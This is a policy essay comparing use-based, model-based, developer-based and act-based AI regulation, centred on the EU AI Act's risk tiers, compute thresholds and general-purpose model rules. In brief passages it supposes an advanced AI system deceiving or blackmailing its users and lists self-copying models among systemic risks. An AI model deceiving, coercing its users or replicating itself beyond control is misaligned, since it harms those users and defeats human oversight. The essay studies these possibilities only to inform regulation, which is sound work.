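# Regulating AI by use or by model: what use-based risk tiers and frontier-model categories leave uncovered

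## What a law on AI can take as its object

A law's object of regulation is the thing whose features decide whether the law applies. A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can cover particular uses, such as hiring or policing. It can cover particular models, usually those that took the most computation to train, or particular companies, such as those that spend more than a set sum on research. It can also attach a duty to an act, such as releasing a model or sharing a fake image. Between 2021 and 2026, governments and legislatures in the European Union and the United States tried all of these objects, and each left out some systems that worried people.

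A rule about a category of product works only if people can tell which products belong to it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that when a definition is vague, some companies obey rules that do not bind them, others break rules without meaning to, and the public pays for the extra enforcement and litigation.

### From model to system to use

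Several parties usually work on an AI product. The developer trains a model, a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, engineers train the model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, using an enormous amount of text. In post-training, they tune it to follow instructions and to perform better at particular skills, such as writing code.

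Few customers can do much with a bare model, so someone has to build an AI system around it, with an interface, filters, and connections to databases or other models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the parameters and source code as the model and everything else as the system, though it notes that there is no common dividing line. The line may matter less than it once did. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so some of their abilities and risks come from the combination and from the computing power that runs it.

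The use comes last, and a different company is often responsible for it. For example, a developer trains a language model, a software firm builds a recruitment product on top of it, and a supermarket chain buys the product to rank job applicants. The supermarket knows what the ranking is for but little about how the model works, and the developer may never hear of the supermarket. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support placing duties on model developers partly because firms further down the chain need a good understanding of a model to build it into products and meet their own legal duties.

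### Use, model, developer, act

Whether a use-based law applies to an AI system depends on the system's purpose, not on how it was built. The best-known example is the EU's risk tiers, which sort AI systems by intended use. The argument for this approach is that harm depends heavily on setting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large general one. The same language model is also harmless when used to draft a menu but consequential when used to turn down a loan.

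The argument against regulating AI by use is that the user often cannot fix the problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, observes that developers are better placed than users to assess what a model can do. Developers can also change its training data or train it to refuse harmful requests, which their customers cannot do. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that an advanced system might deceive or blackmail its own users. Rules for those users would make little sense, because the dangerous tendency would come from training and the users would have few ways to detect it.

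A model-based law applies to a model because of one of its properties, such as the amount of computation used to train it, the kind of data it was trained on, or its test scores. This places the burden on few developers. If most applications are built on a handful of models, a flaw in one of them spreads widely, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* compares this with the largest banks, which governments also regulate at the source. But some risks come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be alarming alone, and a law that applies to each model separately does not cover the combination.

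Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a rule triggered by features of the developer, for example spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By their count, five to ten firms produce the most advanced systems in the United States, and that group changes more slowly than its products do. Such a rule can also cover failures that are not properties of any model, such as a firm letting a foreign government steal a secret algorithm or not vetting staff who could sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates banks partly by size, whereas it approves medicines product by product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is much less favourable to the idea. It warns that small organisations can build influential and risky models, that some leading AI companies have modest head counts, and that a threshold based on general company size could cover a large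 industrial company that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, spending on AI specifically, addresses the risk of covering such companies better than the risk of missing small developers.

The remaining option is to regulate an act. The act may be a developer's, such as releasing a model or placing it on the market, or anyone's, such as committing fraud. Identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already crimes, whatever tool the offender uses. Laws of this kind have the considerable advantage that nobody has to classify technology, but they do not apply if the act never takes place. Suppose a developer keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets, another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples. A law that starts at release would not apply, however capable the model is, though a use-based law on trading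 would.

Lawmakers can choose more than one object. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that other fields routinely regulate both a technology and its uses, in response to the common objection that the state should regulate only uses. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have separate duties for the same aeroplane. A single statute can also combine objects, for instance by using a property of a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulating how those companies handle security and staffing.

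### Training compute

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other model property, largely because developers can estimate it before training starts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is a total rather than a speed, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. For scale, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to Heim and Koessler.

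For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

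Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP separates the two models, although Meta made both in the same year from much the same data.

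The table adds two smaller models. The 125-million-parameter model is the smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and its figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The 8-billion-parameter Llama example comes from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that uses the formula as the standard approximation.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6 × N × D, in FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
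|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | 125 million | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Llama, 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, N in the formula counts only the parameters active for that token. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size hardly matters for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but an estimate 1.6 times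 higher would put the 70-billion-parameter one over the threshold.

Experts also disagree about which operations to count in the total. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sharpened a separate dispute over how well the total still tracks what a model can do.

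### Three systems, and what falls through

Three systems will serve as examples. The first is a CV-screening tool that ranks job applications, which its vendor trained at roughly the scale of the smallest GPT-3 model. The second is a model that proposes new molecules. It was trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and a university laboratory has put its parameters online for anyone to download. The third is a chatbot model about the size of the biggest Llama. It answers questions on almost any subject, and many other companies build products on it.

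A use-based law that lists hiring applies to the CV-screening tool once an employer ranks applicants with it, however small the model is. A law with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not cover the tool, because the vendor used about 44,000 times less compute. A developer-based law covers it only if the vendor is very large.

A use-based law mostly does not cover the protein-design model, because the laboratory offers it for research, and the use that worries people, designing a toxin, would come later and by someone else. The model probably also falls below a general compute threshold, so the laws most likely to cover it are those with a separate, lower threshold for biological models and those that attach duties to publishing a model.

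The large chatbot model took well over 10^25 FLOP to train, so a model-based law covers it. A developer-based law very probably covers the company behind it, because training on that scale is expensive. A use-based law applies later, when somebody builds the model into a hiring product, for instance, and it covers that product.

A law is under-inclusive when it leaves out things that cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and over-inclusive when it covers things that do not. The protein-design model shows why under-inclusion can be serious. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Some scientific models need so little compute that a threshold designed for chatbots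 places no practical limit on them.

A compute threshold can cover too many models. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model may be general-purpose. But its examples include models trained with ten times as much compute that are not general-purpose because they only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. The Commission excludes these by also testing what a model can do. Use-based laws can overreach too. A 2025 Texas bill covered AI that had a material effect on access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording could have reached a small business that only advertised a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

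Any simple trigger will cover some models it should leave out and miss some it should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives two reasons: most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and lawmakers have to base the cutoff on something measurable, which is seldom the risk itself. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. At 10^26 FLOP, neither of the two large Llama models is covered. At 10^23 both are, but so are many others; only two models had passed that mark in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of the Institute for Law & AI's article. Adding a second condition involves the same tradeoff, since joining it to the first with "or" covers more models and joining it with "and" covers fewer.

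The threshold cannot sensibly be lowered far enough to cover the CV-screening tool, which is still more than 400 times too small at 10^23. That gap comes from the law's choice of object. Many other gaps have different causes and need different repairs. Some are deliberate: American labour law exempts businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year from certain record-keeping duties because legislators wanted to spare small firms. A system can also fall within a law's object and still go unregulated in practice. According to the California report, an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread noncompliance followed.

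### Triggers and rules

How much damage a badly placed threshold does depends on what happens to those who cross it. When an American bank reaches $250 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely but still allows it to be that large, so the asset figure is a trigger for scrutiny. The American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, is a rule because it determines what manufacturers may sell.

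Most specialists want compute to serve only as a trigger. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and think it should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must finally take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two kinds of threshold that could help determine those measures. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, beyond which a developer must add safeguards before going ahead. A risk threshold sets the acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. In the United States, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, but because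 estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

Over-inclusion is less burdensome under a trigger than under a rule. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer files some reports and runs some tests, and the regulator can then require nothing more. Under-inclusion remains a serious problem, because a dangerous model that never sets off the trigger may never be examined.

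Timing also limits what can serve as a trigger. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can test abilities only once a model exists and count users only after release. A duty to take care over training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that using dangerous abilities as the trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Developers are less likely to avoid measuring compute and research spending, since they have to track both for their own budgets.

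## The European Union's risk tiers, which sort AI systems by intended use

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's legislation, proposed an AI law on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the national governments amended it over the next three years, and it entered into force as the AI Act on 1 August 2024. Both the proposal and the final Act sort AI systems into tiers by intended use.

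The 2021 proposal had four tiers. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, a company could sell an AI system only after showing that it met a list of requirements. Chatbots and a few other kinds of system had a lighter transparency duty, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. All other AI systems had no new duties. *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in the European criminal-law journal eucrim, gives spam filters as an example of this last group.

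The tiers remain, but the list of prohibited practices has grown. In October 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page listed nine, the newest of which concerns tools that make sexual images of real people.

### Why the Commission chose uses

The practice of sorting AI systems by intended use comes from product-safety law. A manufacturer must state what a medical device is for and show that it is safe for that purpose before selling it in the EU. The same software can be a medical device if sold for diagnosing heart disease and an ordinary app if sold for counting steps. The AI Act adopts this idea and much of the wording. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission explains that classification follows a system's intended purpose, "in line with the existing EU product safety legislation".

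Borrowing the method also had a practical advantage, because many AI systems go into products that already need a safety assessment. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission planned to add the AI requirements to the existing checks on machinery, toys and medical devices, so that manufacturers would not face a second procedure. Cars and aircraft have their own older regimes, and the Commission meant to take the AI requirements into account in later rules for those sectors.

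The memorandum's main argument for regulating uses is proportionality. It notes that the same techniques produce both AI's benefits and its risks. A rule aimed at a technique would therefore burden harmless products along with harmful ones. The Commission wanted to intervene only in concrete situations that gave justified cause for concern. It also wanted a lasting law, with a broad definition of AI and a way to adapt the rules as new concerns emerged.

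Legal and political circumstances also favored sorting AI systems by use. Most of the proposal rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and some member states were already considering national AI rules that could have split that market. In October 2020 the heads of government had asked the Commission to define clearly which AI applications were high-risk. A Commission white paper earlier that year had suggested a two-part test, quoted in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), under which an application would be high-risk if both its sector and the way people used it there carried significant risks. The 2021 proposal replaced the test with a list. None of these reasons depends on judging that a model cannot be dangerous in itself. The Commission was adapting a familiar kind of law to a market in which many AI systems still served a single purpose.

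### From a stated purpose to a set of duties

Classification starts with the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. It treats misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee as a separate category, outside the intended purpose.

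The provider then compares this purpose with the law. If it amounts to a prohibited practice, the provider may not sell the system. Otherwise, the system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, such as software that helps control a surgical robot, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is among the specific uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

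A system has to match a listed use, not just belong to a listed area. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is biometric, for instance, but it only compares the user with one stored record, and the European Commission treats it as unregulated because the risk to fundamental rights is small.

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), which legislators added during the negotiations. The article exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It never exempts a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies,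 but must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

A supermarket chain might buy a CV-screening tool to rank job applicants. No product-safety law covers the tool, but Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The vendor cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), because scoring applicants is profiling. The vendor of a program that only detects duplicate applications could use it, because the Act's preamble gives that as an example of a narrow procedural task.

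The screening tool is therefore high-risk, and both companies have duties. The vendor has to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and make the tool suitably accurate and secure. It also has to register the tool and check its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which the Act provides outside assessors. The supermarket has to follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal effects.

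A spam filter has no high-risk or transparency duties, because keeping junk out of an inbox is neither a prohibited practice nor a listed high-risk use, no product-safety law covers it, and the filter does not converse with anyone. This remains true if the filter wrongly discards a job application, since classification depends on the system's purpose and not on every consequence. An employer that reconfigured the filter to separate strong applications from weak ones, however, would change its purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

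### What the method covers well

The CV-screening tool's risk tier does not depend on its training compute or its vendor's size. A two-person firm selling a cheap statistical model for ranking applicants has the same basic duties as a multinational selling an expensive one, though the Act simplifies some paperwork for smaller firms. This suits the harm, because an applicant screened out by either firm's tool loses the same job.

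A stated purpose also makes the requirements more definite. It is hard to judge whether a language model is accurate, or whether its training data are representative, without knowing what the model is for. If a tool ranks applicants for supermarket jobs, a tester can compare the scores of men and women with similar experience and check whether the training data include people like the applicants.

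Regulating AI by intended use also covers the organizations that buy it. The European Commission acknowledges that some risks to fundamental rights become fully visible only in the context of use, so the Act requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess those risks themselves. A law that applied only to model developers would not cover a supermarket or bank that uses a model someone else built.

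### What it leaves out

Some systems are outside the Act because legislators exempted them, notably those designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Other systems and harms fall outside because the Act sorts systems by intended use. Two responses to the Commission's public consultation raised this problem in August 2021, less than four months after the proposal. One was the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The other was *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), in which Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, researchers in Cambridge and Valencia, generally supported the risk-based approach but thought it would miss important cases.

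Both groups worried about systems with no single purpose, and both used GPT-3 as their example. The institute expected later systems to be even more general. According to extracts in *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a set of reading notes from AI Digital Ethics Utrecht, it wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses instead of "a limited set of stated intended purposes". *Brakel2021FLIPosition* objects that a general system has endless possible misuses. This is a fair objection to requiring providers to examine every misuse, but the Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. The institute's proposal would have moved the same inquiry earlier, to the decision about which systems are high-risk.

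Another difficulty is that a provider can describe only the uses it knows about. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3's unexpected ability to write computer code. Clarke and colleagues also found it unclear from the proposal which company had to meet the high-risk requirements if one trained a general language model and another adapted it to make decisions in healthcare. They warned that this uncertainty could become a loophole.

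Harms that build up across many uses are also hard to classify by intended purpose. Clarke and colleagues imagined digital assistants that steer people towards certain products or ideologies. The effect on any one user might be negligible, but the combined effect on markets or democracy could be large. The Future of Life Institute made the same point about the micro-targeting of voters, as AI Digital Ethics Utrecht reports. The 2021 proposal defined high risk by the danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and sorted systems one at a time, so a provider could truthfully report that its assistant did little harm to any one person. Clarke and colleagues wanted the Commission to be able to list systems that posed a substantial risk to society.

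The third omission is any harmful use that is not on the list. In 2021 the Cambridge and Valencia group used the example of an assistant that gives people financial, legal or medical advice, which they did not think any of the eight areas covered. The Commission could add uses to Annex III only if they fell within those areas and were at least as risky as the uses already there. Clarke and colleagues recommended deleting the restriction to the eight areas, but the legislators kept it. Although the Commission reviews the list every year, adding a use in a ninth area still requires new legislation.

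Much of this omission comes from the decision to use a closed list, which is separate from the decision to regulate uses. A use-based law could cover any use that poses a serious risk and list some uses only as examples. Companies would then find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them, and legal certainty was one of the Commission's main aims. The failure to cover harms from many uses at once is more closely tied to regulating by use, since even an open-ended list would sort systems one use at a time.

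Clarke and colleagues also expected some companies to understate AI's role in their decisions. A firm might use AI to discover a rule for choosing employees, delete the model, and have its managers apply the rule by hand. Article 6(3) makes this concern more pressing, because a provider can now avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system only does preparatory work for a human decision. Inspectors can check the register and the written assessment, but these records exist only if the provider accepts that its system matches a use listed in Annex III.

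### Broad marketing under the 2026 draft guidelines

The Commission returned to systems without a single purpose in draft guidelines on the high-risk tier, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines missed their original February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful across a wide range of contexts and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies especially where the system can plausibly serve such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

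If a company advertises a chatbot as an assistant for any office task and says nothing about hiring, the chatbot is a high-risk system under the draft, even though nobody designed it to rank applicants. To avoid this classification, the company would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly and concretely in all its material. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's website showed a manager using the chatbot to sort CVs.

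The draft also limits how far a provider can rely on Article 6(3), according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026). A tool that directs a recruiter to relevant information may be doing preparatory work, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is not. This partly addresses the concern about companies understating AI's role.

It is uncertain whether a court would accept the guidelines' reading of broad marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could argue that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and that a merely foreseeable use falls outside that definition. The Commission could reply that a company advertising a system for every task has specified hiring among them. That reply seems persuasive for the office assistant, but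 it is weaker for a system whose provider says very little about what it is for.

Even if the courts accept this reading, it fixes only one of the omissions. It brings a general chatbot under the high-risk rules because the chatbot could serve a use listed in Annex III, so it does not address uses missing from the annex or harms that accumulate across many users. A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties by convincingly excluding the listed uses, even if its chatbot could help someone design a toxin.

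If the supermarket then ignores the exclusion and ranks applicants with the chatbot, it has changed the system's purpose and takes over the provider's duties. It would have to show that the training data were suitable and the results accurate, even though it did not build the system. The Act normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over documentation, but not if that provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The separate rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added after 2021, require model developers to give some information to companies that build on their models. Even so, the supermarket would have difficulty finding or correcting a fault in the model.

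### The delay to the high-risk duties

All these gaps would remain even if every rule in the Act applied today. At the end of 2026, delays also leave a gap for systems that the tiers plainly cover. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the duties for AI systems that are high-risk through product law by a year.

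| Tier | Example | Duties start | Original date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | February 2025; December 2026 for the ninth ban | February 2025 for the first eight |
| High-risk, Annex III | CV-screening tool | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk, product law | Safety software in a surgical robot | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency | Chatbot | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
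| No new duties | Spam filter | None | None |

The delay arose partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023, and they missed their deadline of August 2025. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the vendor of a CV-screening tool has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate. The European Union also cites the slow creation of national supervisory authorities, and concludes that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs too much. A law that regulated models would also need standards and inspectors, so the delay had little to do with regulating by use. Until December 2027, the vendor of the CV-screening tool has none of the duties attached to its high-risk classification, though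 data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to the tool's use.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, a change to the design of the tiers that will last beyond 2028. Under the new definition, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not make the product high-risk, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. The legislators thought the old wording made the high-risk tier broader than the risks justified.

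The delay may also have effects long after the new dates. Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only once their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that selling a single unit extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Chatbots are likely to lose the exemption quickly because companies redesign them often, but a small screening tool that does one job could keep it for years.

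## How the EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, unlike its high-risk duties, which were delayed. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers amend and adopt laws, took more than two years to add them.

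### An exemption, then duties

The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates among national governments every six months, and the government holding it writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021 and exempted general-purpose AI in its draft. The Council's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), justifies the exemption on the grounds that a company supplying general-purpose technology may have little or no influence over whether systems others build with it comply with the law.

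In the draft that followed a week later, the Council of the EU stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose. Since the risk tiers depend on intended purpose, such a system could not be high-risk, and selling or using it would create no duties. Duties began only when someone gave the system a regulated purpose or built it into a product that had one, and that person then counted as the provider. If a software firm turned a large language model into a CV-screening tool, the firm would have had all the duties, including providing evidence about training data it had never seen, and the model's developer would have had none.

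France took over in January 2022, and its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted the exemption. If someone could use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, or as part of a high-risk system, its provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements. That meant managing risks, checking the training data, documenting the system, writing instructions, and making the system accurate and secure. France left out record-keeping and human oversight, presumably because both depend heavily on where people use a system. To fit these duties into a law built on intended purpose, France redefined the term to mean, for a general-purpose system, any possible high-risk use.

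The French draft had two large exceptions. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The duties also did not apply to small and medium-sized companies.

In the second half of 2022, the Czech presidency postponed the duties further. On 18 November the governments' ambassadors unanimously approved a text under which some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the likely effects and written a separate implementing act explaining how. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) presents this as a way for member states to keep the final say.

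On 6 December, ministers adopted the ambassadors' text as the Council's negotiating position, known as its general approach. The text had been finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### Parliament's foundation models

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its version of the AI Act. Its committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of the year, but the full Parliament did not vote until 14 June. By then the text included duties for developers of foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

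Developers would have to look for risks, test their models and document them. Gstrein and colleagues describe the aim as catching problems such as language bias early in development, whatever product the model later went into. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), Parliament also added duties for developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video, who would have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

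Parliament's text changed what the law would cover, as well as adding duties. The Council's text covered a system because of a high-risk use it might be put to, while Parliament's covered a model because of how its developer had trained it and how widely others could adapt it. Duties could therefore apply to a model before anyone had identified a listed use for it.

### The objection from Berlin, Paris and Rome

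Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission first met on the day of Parliament's vote, but they left foundation models until late in the talks. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023) shows that in mid-October they had outlines of a possible compromise but no draft wording. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had made some progress with a tiered scheme that put stricter requirements on more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed it.

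In a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, the three governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the inherent risks lie in the application. They instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its performance. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

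The first statement described the 2021 proposal correctly, but it was weaker as an argument against Parliament's text, because a compulsory model card also imposes a duty on a model's developer regardless of how the model is used. The governments had accepted that developers should have some duties, but disagreed with Parliament about whether anyone could enforce them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both developing foundation models.

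On 28 November the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise that kept two tiers but imposed what the Council of the EU called "only very limited obligations". It followed Parliament in regulating models, which it renamed general-purpose AI models. It also proposed two thresholds for identifying models with systemic risk: more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

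A further draft from 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), widened the strict tier by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. It also added adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Apparently in exchange, it required model evaluations only in the strict tier, whereas the November draft had required them from every developer of a general-purpose model.

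The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The two tiers of model

The Act now contains a separate set of rules for general-purpose models alongside the use-based tiers. Articles 53 and 55 set out the duties. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

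| Duty of the developer | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
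| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the lighter open-source duties, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the exemption is justified because a developer cannot control what people do with a model once anyone can download it, so the burden moves to whoever deploys it. But this loss of control can also be a reason against the exemption, since a developer that cannot recall a dangerous model has more reason to test it before release. The legislators evidently accepted this argument for the most capable models, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

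The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. Examples in the December draft included help with chemical or biological weapons, automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, large-scale disinformation, and models that copy themselves. None of these risks depends on a use listed in Annex III.

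Article 51 provides two routes into the strict tier. The first covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

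The other route is designation. The Commission can place a general-purpose model in the strict tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
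- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

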